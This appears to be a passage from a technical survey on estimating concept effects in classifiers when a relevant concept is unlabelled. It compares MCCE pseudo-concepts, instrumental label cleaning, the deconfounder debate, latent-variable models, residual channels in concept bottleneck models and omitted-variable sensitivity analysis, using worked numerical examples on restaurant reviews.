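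The pseudo-concept can help when the loss is non-linear and the hidden concept is independent of the observed one. When the log-odds were 2F + 2.2D and decor was hidden but independent of food, the logistic regression gave food a coefficient of 0.93. A pseudo-concept that captures decor restores it to 2. MCCE can therefore correct this shrinkage, but it does not correct confounding. Khan and Calder's proofs cover only the linear case, though their simulations with count data suggested similar results.

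### The case for the method

MCCE fits the classifier's outputs better than the labels alone do, and it is a usable predictor. It also shows how much of a prediction the labels leave unexplained.

The projection also usefully makes the coefficients identifiable, meaning that the data determine a single value for each. It assigns everything that the encoding shares with a label to the label. Rügamer shows that this doesn't reduce expressive power, provided there are more texts than columns. *deepregression* (2021) describes software that uses the projection for the same purpose, to widen the range of possible predictions without changing the linear effects. This is a problem for MCCE because a hidden confounder biases the linear effects, and correcting that bias requires changing them.

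Rügamer's preferred procedure shows this. It trains the model without the projection, then moves the shared part from the network to the labels. In the example, with S as the encoding, training gives food a coefficient of 2, and the adjustment changes it to 2.5.

Gao and Chen define the effect with all other concepts held constant, so 2.5 is not the effect they define. It could be defended as a well-defined quantity that does not depend on the encoder. It is what Lin and colleagues call the natural effect, and it is the total effect if the hidden concept is a mediator. But a regression on the labels gives the same number without any encodings.

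The strongest defence of MCCE relies on recomputing the pseudo-concept from a different encoding. If an encoding captured the hidden concepts and contained nothing about the treated one, MCCE would return the correct effect, as in the first row of the table of encodings. An analyst might come close to this by deleting every sentence about the food before encoding the review, whereas Gao and Chen encode the whole review. With those sentences deleted, the projection would be an unnecessary step in an ordinary adjustment for the text, which would still need overlap.

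Their program may also differ from their formulas in a way that reduces the bias. Two checks would settle this without new data. The first is to fit the same linear model with and without the pseudo-concepts and compare the label coefficients. The second is to recompute the errors after subtracting the model's own prediction for the original text instead of the classifier's output. If the coefficients match and MCCE's lead disappears, the pseudo-concepts improved the fit without reducing the bias.

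## Modelling hidden concepts, or bounding their influence

MCCE's pseudo-concepts cannot change the coefficients of the labelled concepts, so correcting for a hidden concept requires another method. Researchers have tried cleaning the labels, inferring the hidden variable from the data, and giving it a separate channel inside the model. Statisticians can also leave the estimate uncorrected and calculate how far off it could be.

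### Cleaning the labels with two-stage regression

A hidden influence can distort the concept labels as well as the output. An annotator labelled a pelagic cormorant's back and tail as green in one photograph, apparently because of the colour of the surroundings and the reflections. The photograph is from a set of 11,788 covering 200 bird species, annotated for 312 concepts. In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) developed a way to remove such errors from concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts from the input and then the class from those concepts.

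In their causal graph, the species y determines the true concepts d, apart from some noise, and both shape the photograph x. A hidden variable u, such as the lighting, affects the photograph and also the annotation c:

c = d + h(u)

They assume that u is unrelated to the species. This makes the species an instrument, meaning a variable that is related to the concept but independent of the hidden confounder. Averaging the annotations over all photographs of one species then reduces the contribution of u to a constant that is the same for every species:

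E[c | y] = f₁(y) + constant

The method has four steps:

1. Compute the expected annotation for each class. For the birds, this is the average annotation for the species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the photograph, along with its uncertainty about them.
3. Train a second network to predict the species from concept values drawn from the first network's predictions.
4. Subtract each concept's average over the whole data set and rank the concepts by what remains.

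In simulated data with a known answer, ordinary training stayed biased no matter how many examples it used, while the two-stage method came closer to the true concepts. That method recovered them almost perfectly in large samples when the hidden variable and the class affected separate directions of the data.

On the bird photographs, the method gave the concept "green back" a value of 0.11 for the cormorant, on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the species average of 0.12. The model's five best guesses included the right species 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. When Bahadori and Heckerman deleted the concepts that each model ranked lowest and retrained the species predictor, accuracy held up better relative to its starting point with the two-stage ranking. They also report that the concepts predicted from photographs agreed better with the species averages, with a rank correlation of 0.508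 instead of 0.406, but this is weak evidence because the first network had learned from those averages.

They did not test the method on text, and its main assumption fails for an unlabelled opinion in a review, because the quality of the service affects the rating, whereas the lighting does not affect a bird's species. In the invented example, N = 2F + S with service unlabelled, reviews that praise the food score 3 or 1 and reviews that criticise it score −3 or −1. The score therefore determines the food label, so the first step changes nothing and food's coefficient stays at 2.5 instead of 2. If the first step is a linear regression, the coefficient rises to 2.8 and the estimated effect is 5.6 instead of 4.

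Real ratings also take only five values, so the first step would give every four-star review the same food value, including those that complain about the food. A regression needs those reviews to separate the effect of food from that of service. The method suits errors unrelated to the rating, such as those caused by sarcasm that misleads annotators about the food.

### Inferring a shared cause from the labelled concepts

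Labelled concepts often vary together because they have a common cause, and their correlations might reveal it. Wang and Blei (2018) proposed a method based on this idea, the deconfounder, in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*. In their example, a film producer wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre affects both the cast and the revenue, but nobody has recorded it. The producer fits a factor model, which gives each film a hidden variable that accounts for which actors tend to appear together. The producer then includes the estimated value of this variable in the revenue regression as a substitute for genre.

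Wang and Blei argued that an analyst can check how well the factor model fits the casts, but not whether a list of confounders is complete. They still had to assume that no hidden variable affects both the revenue and only one of the actors. For reviews, the concepts would replace the actors and the restaurant's overall quality would replace the genre. An unlabelled opinion about prices that was correlated with only the food concept would violate the assumption, because it would not show up in the correlations among the labels.

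D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, showed that even a correct factor model can leave the effects undetermined. Suppose that reviews have numerical scores for food, decor and noise. Each score is the restaurant's quality plus independent variation of the same size, and the unlabelled service score behaves in the same way. The classifier returns

0.5 × (food + decor + noise) + 2 × service

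A regression on the three labelled scores gives each a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.5. Let β be the true coefficient of each labelled score and γ the effect of quality through the service. The correlations fix only the combination

β + γ/4 = 1

The true values are β = 0.5 and γ = 2, but β = 1 with γ = 0 fits the data equally well, and so does β = 0 with γ = 4. If all the scores are normally distributed, every β from −0.12 to 2.12 is possible. So the data do not show whether better food raises the output at all. In D'Amour's numerical example, the effects consistent with the data ranged from ones with the wrong sign to ones nearly twice the true size. The range did not shrink, relative to the effects, when he increased the number of causes and made each one's effect correspondingly smaller.

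D'Amour also proved that when the factor model has only one solution, any confounding leaves the effects undetermined unless the analyst restricts the form of the relationship between the hidden variable, the causes and the outcome. If there are so many causes that they reveal the hidden variable exactly, overlap fails, because the hidden variable is then a function of the causes and an analyst cannot change them freely while holding it fixed. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) makes the same objection.

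The dispute also concerned the logic of the original proof. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) pointed out in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* that a variable can explain all the dependence among the causes without capturing what confounds their effect on the outcome. For example, suppose that opinions of food and service are independent coin flips, and that reviewers write with enthusiasm exactly when the two opinions differ. The opinions are unrelated to each other, so there is no dependence for a factor model to explain. Enthusiasm is also unrelated to either opinion on its own, but the two opinions together determine it, so it can confound their joint effect on the output.

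Wang and Blei defended the method in a reply, also called *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019). They maintained that its foundations were intact but conceded that it increases the variance of the estimates, and advised against using it when the causes affect one another. They later added two assumptions. Ogburn and colleagues agreed that these assumptions make the factor model control for confounding, but noted that the assumptions also make the substitute a function of the causes. Some of the original theorems then refer to impossible cases, such as the average outcome when a cause equals 1 and its square equals 10.

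Ogburn and colleagues criticise the use of factor models but accept that the method can work when the hidden variable sorts the data into groups and each cause has the same effect in every group. Wang and Blei tested it on partly simulated data about smoking and genetics and on real data about films, but not on text. CEBaB has only four concepts, which would give a factor model little information about a hidden variable.

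### Inferring the hidden concept from the input

D'Amour recommended finding proxies, which are extra variables that the hidden confounder also affects. For a classifier's output, the image or text itself is such a proxy. UnCoVAEr, a 2026 method for images, uses the image this way. *Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding* describes it as a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a few hidden numbers from which it can reconstruct the input. UnCoVAEr also uses the labelled concepts and the outcomes to learn these numbers. The analyst then holds the numbers fixed when estimating a concept's effect.

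Many sets of hidden numbers can fit the same data and, like the encodings in MCCE, reproduce every score while implying different effects for the treated concept. A proof of identifiability has to rule out the sets that imply the wrong effect. UnCoVAEr comes with a proof that, under standard assumptions, it learns a representation sufficient for the back-door criterion. In tests on images (handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities) rather than text, its estimates were less biased than those from methods that adjust for image features, generate counterfactual images or use other hidden-variable models.

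Earlier models of this type had weaker support. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) criticises CEVAE, an influential early version, because its main theorem assumes that the model has already recovered the hidden confounder, which is the hard part. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) evaluates CEVAE only as an estimator, regardless of what its latent variables represent, and lists reasons why it might still converge to a wrong answer. The data may not determine the effect, the model may fit the data equally well in several ways, and even the best possible fit may not give the correct effect.

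Repeating the training does not necessarily expose this problem. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) compares models on data sets built to contain a hidden confounder. In one data set, the treatment is whether a celebrity looks young, the outcome is heavy make-up, and the hidden confounder is attractiveness. An ordinary variational autoencoder gave nearly the same estimate from five random starting points, but this agreement reflected the model's own tendencies, since the data determine only a range for the effect.

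### A separate channel for what the labels miss

A concept bottleneck model predicts badly if its list of concepts is incomplete. Some designers therefore add a residual channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that the model can fill with whatever helps its predictions. The channel plays a role similar to that of MCCE's pseudo-concepts, but it need not be orthogonal to the labels.

Such channels are prone to leakage, in which a model's internal representations carry more information about the task or about other concepts than the true concept values do. Suppose a model has a food label F and one residual number, z = F + S, and predicts F + z. This equals 2F + S, so every prediction is right. But if a user changes F from −1 to +1 and keeps z fixed, z still contains the old value of F, so the output rises by 2 rather than the correct 4.

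In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which correcting a concept makes a model's predictions worse. They define the harm as the average prediction loss after the correction minus the average loss before it, with the residual channel held fixed. Suppose a model misreads the food opinion in one review out of ten, and its residual channel marks those reviews. The model can learn to reverse the food opinion in the marked reviews and so predict every rating correctly. If a user then corrects the food label in a marked review, the model reverses the corrected label.

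Earlier work proposed two conditions under which leakage would be harmless: the channel contains everything about the task that the concepts miss, and the information about each labelled concept stays in that concept's own representation. Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can do arbitrarily large damage even if the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes.

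They also found more harm in models with less complete concept lists. A common remedy is to train the model to predict well after a user has corrected every labelled concept. This reduced the harm from correcting all of them but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some. Adding a penalty whenever a further correction raises the loss reduced both the frequency and the size of the harm. Partial corrections matter for concept effects because an analyst who switches one label also changes only some of the concepts. But the penalty targets accuracy, so a model can have a low penalty and still give an effect of 2 instead of 4.

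Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the channel change when a user corrects a concept. Their model treats the concepts and the residual numbers as jointly normally distributed. When a concept changes, each residual number moves by the size of the change times its covariance with the concept, divided by the concept's variance. They tested the model on photographs of birds and other animals after removing some of the concepts, cutting 112 to 22 in one case and 85 to 9 in another. It predicted better than its competitors when concepts were missing, and corrections still improved its predictions.

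This update is useful for correcting a model's misreading of a review, because learning that the diner liked the food is evidence that the diner also liked the service. In a counterfactual, however, the food improves while the service stays the same. Suppose z = S and the model has learned the correlation of 0.5 found across reviews. Changing the food from −1 to +1 moves z by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the output rises by 5. The output also rises by 5 if z is F + S or 2F + S. With the update, the estimated effect no longer depends on how the channel stores its information, but it is the same biased effect that a regression without service labels would give.

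Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, instead allowed no residual channel. They attached a concept layer to an existing network and made the final output depend only on that layer. Extra training objectives push the effects of concepts absent from an input to zero and the effects of those present to add up to the output. They measured success by the share of the output's changes that passes through the concepts labelled as present.

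They then made the concept lists worse in two control tasks, flying an aircraft behind another and driving a car in a video game. They removed and merged concepts, mislabelled some of the data and, to test for the opposite error, added a placebo concept. The table gives the share for the changes that resemble missing or faulty labels.

| Concept labels | Aircraft control | Driving game |
|---|---|---|
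| Full list | 97.3% | 75.3% |
| One concept removed | 79.9–94.6% | 65.8–82.1% |
| Two concepts merged | 95.6–97.4% | 56.9–95.7% |
| 10% label noise | 71.6% | 61.8% |

Wrong labels were more harmful than a missing concept in both tasks, even though the models predicted the concepts almost as accurately as before. In the driving game, removing a concept sometimes raised the share.

These figures do not measure omitted-variable bias. If food is the only labelled concept and its representation also encodes opinion of the service, the whole effect passes through food and the share is 100%, although part of the effect comes from service. The method also assumes that the concept list contains the main factors behind the output, an assumption that fails when a concept is hidden. Rountree and colleagues evaluated it on the two control tasks and bird photographs, not on text.

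### Bounding the bias

An analyst who cannot recover the hidden concept can still ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, express omitted-variable bias through two partial R-squared values, each between 0 and 1:

- **R²_output** is the share of the output's variance, after accounting for the labels, that the hidden concept explains.
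- **R²_concept** is the share of the treated concept's variance, after accounting for the other labels, that the hidden concept explains.

The size of the bias in the treated concept's coefficient is

|bias| = √( R²_output × R²_concept / (1 − R²_concept) ) × sd(output) / sd(concept)

Here sd is the standard deviation of the residuals. The output is regressed on all the labels, and the treated concept on the other labels. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that the ratio converts the bias into the outcome's units.

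In most studies, both shares are unknown. Cinelli and Hazlett's main example concerns the effect of exposure to violence on attitudes towards peace, and much of the variation in those attitudes could be unrelated to any confounder. A classifier's output has no such noise once the text is fixed. If one column represents the combined contribution of everything the labels miss, R²_output is 1, and only R²_concept remains unknown.

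In the invented example, hiding service leaves the output with a standard deviation of √0.75 = 0.87. Service has a correlation of 0.5 with food, so R²_concept is 0.25. The bias is √(0.25/0.75) × 0.87 = 0.5, which matches the omitted-variable formula. An analyst without service labels knows the 0.87 but not the 0.25, so they have to consider a range of values for R²_concept.

| R²_concept | Correlation with food | Size of the bias in food's coefficient | Range for the effect of food |
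|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 4.6 to 5.4 |
| 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 4.4 to 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.0 to 6.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| 0.89 | 0.94 | 2.50 | 0 to 10 |

The ranges extend in both directions because the data do not show whether the hidden concept raises or lowers the estimate. An analyst who is sure that the hidden concept correlates positively with food and raises the output can discard the upper half of each range.

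Cinelli and Hazlett summarise such calculations in their own version of the robustness value, the level that both shares would have to reach together to reduce the estimated effect to zero. With f² as the variance that the treated concept explains divided by the variance left over, it is

RV = ½ ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² )

Food explains 6.25 of the output's variance of 7, so f² is 6.25/0.75 = 8.33 and the robustness value is about 0.90. The extreme scenario fits a classifier better, because it sets R²_output to 1. Removing the effect then requires an R²_concept of 6.25/7 = 0.89, the share of the output's variance that food explains. No plausible hidden opinion would correlate with the food that strongly, so the analyst can be confident that praise for the food raises the score.

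The ranking of concepts is much more fragile. In N = 2F + S + 2.2D with service hidden, the regression gives food a coefficient of 2.5 and decor 2.2. A bias of 0.3 in food's coefficient would account for the gap, and that requires an R²_concept of only 0.11, or a correlation of about 0.33. The actual R²_concept is 0.25, more than twice that. An analyst who wants to rank concepts should therefore calculate how much bias would close the gap between two of them, not how much would remove either effect.

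Some estimates fail even the easier test. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the approach to machine-learning estimators and, in one example, estimates how demand responds to price. The robustness values are only about 1% to 2%, depending on the model, and the paper concludes that remaining variation in buyers' true incomes could plausibly overturn the results.

Sensitivity analysis requires a judgement about how large R²_concept could be. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists several proposals that compare the hidden variable with observed ones, for example by assuming it is as strongly related to the treatment as the strongest observed confounder. Cinelli and Hazlett found problems with a common way of doing this and derived formal bounds to replace it. The comparison can still mislead. In the classifier with food, decor and hidden service, decor is unrelated to food, so a hidden concept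 like decor would cause no bias, but service causes a bias of 0.5.

The leftover standard deviation must also come from a regression on the labels alone. Including MCCE's pseudo-concept makes it zero, and an analyst who put that zero into the formula might conclude that there is no bias.

Adjusting for an encoding requires a related calculation, because the encoding may omit some of the text's content. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) derives a bound from two similar shares without assuming a linear model. However, the overlap problem returns if the full text is the benchmark, because both shares can then reach 1, which makes the bound of little use.

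If the analyst suspects that a particular concept is missing, a small labelled sample can replace guesswork. If annotators labelled the service in 200 reviews, the analyst could estimate a correlation of 0.5 with food to within about 0.1. That would put the bias in food's coefficient between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, if service were the only missing concept. The analyst could also find the direction of the bias by regressing the output on both labels within the sample.
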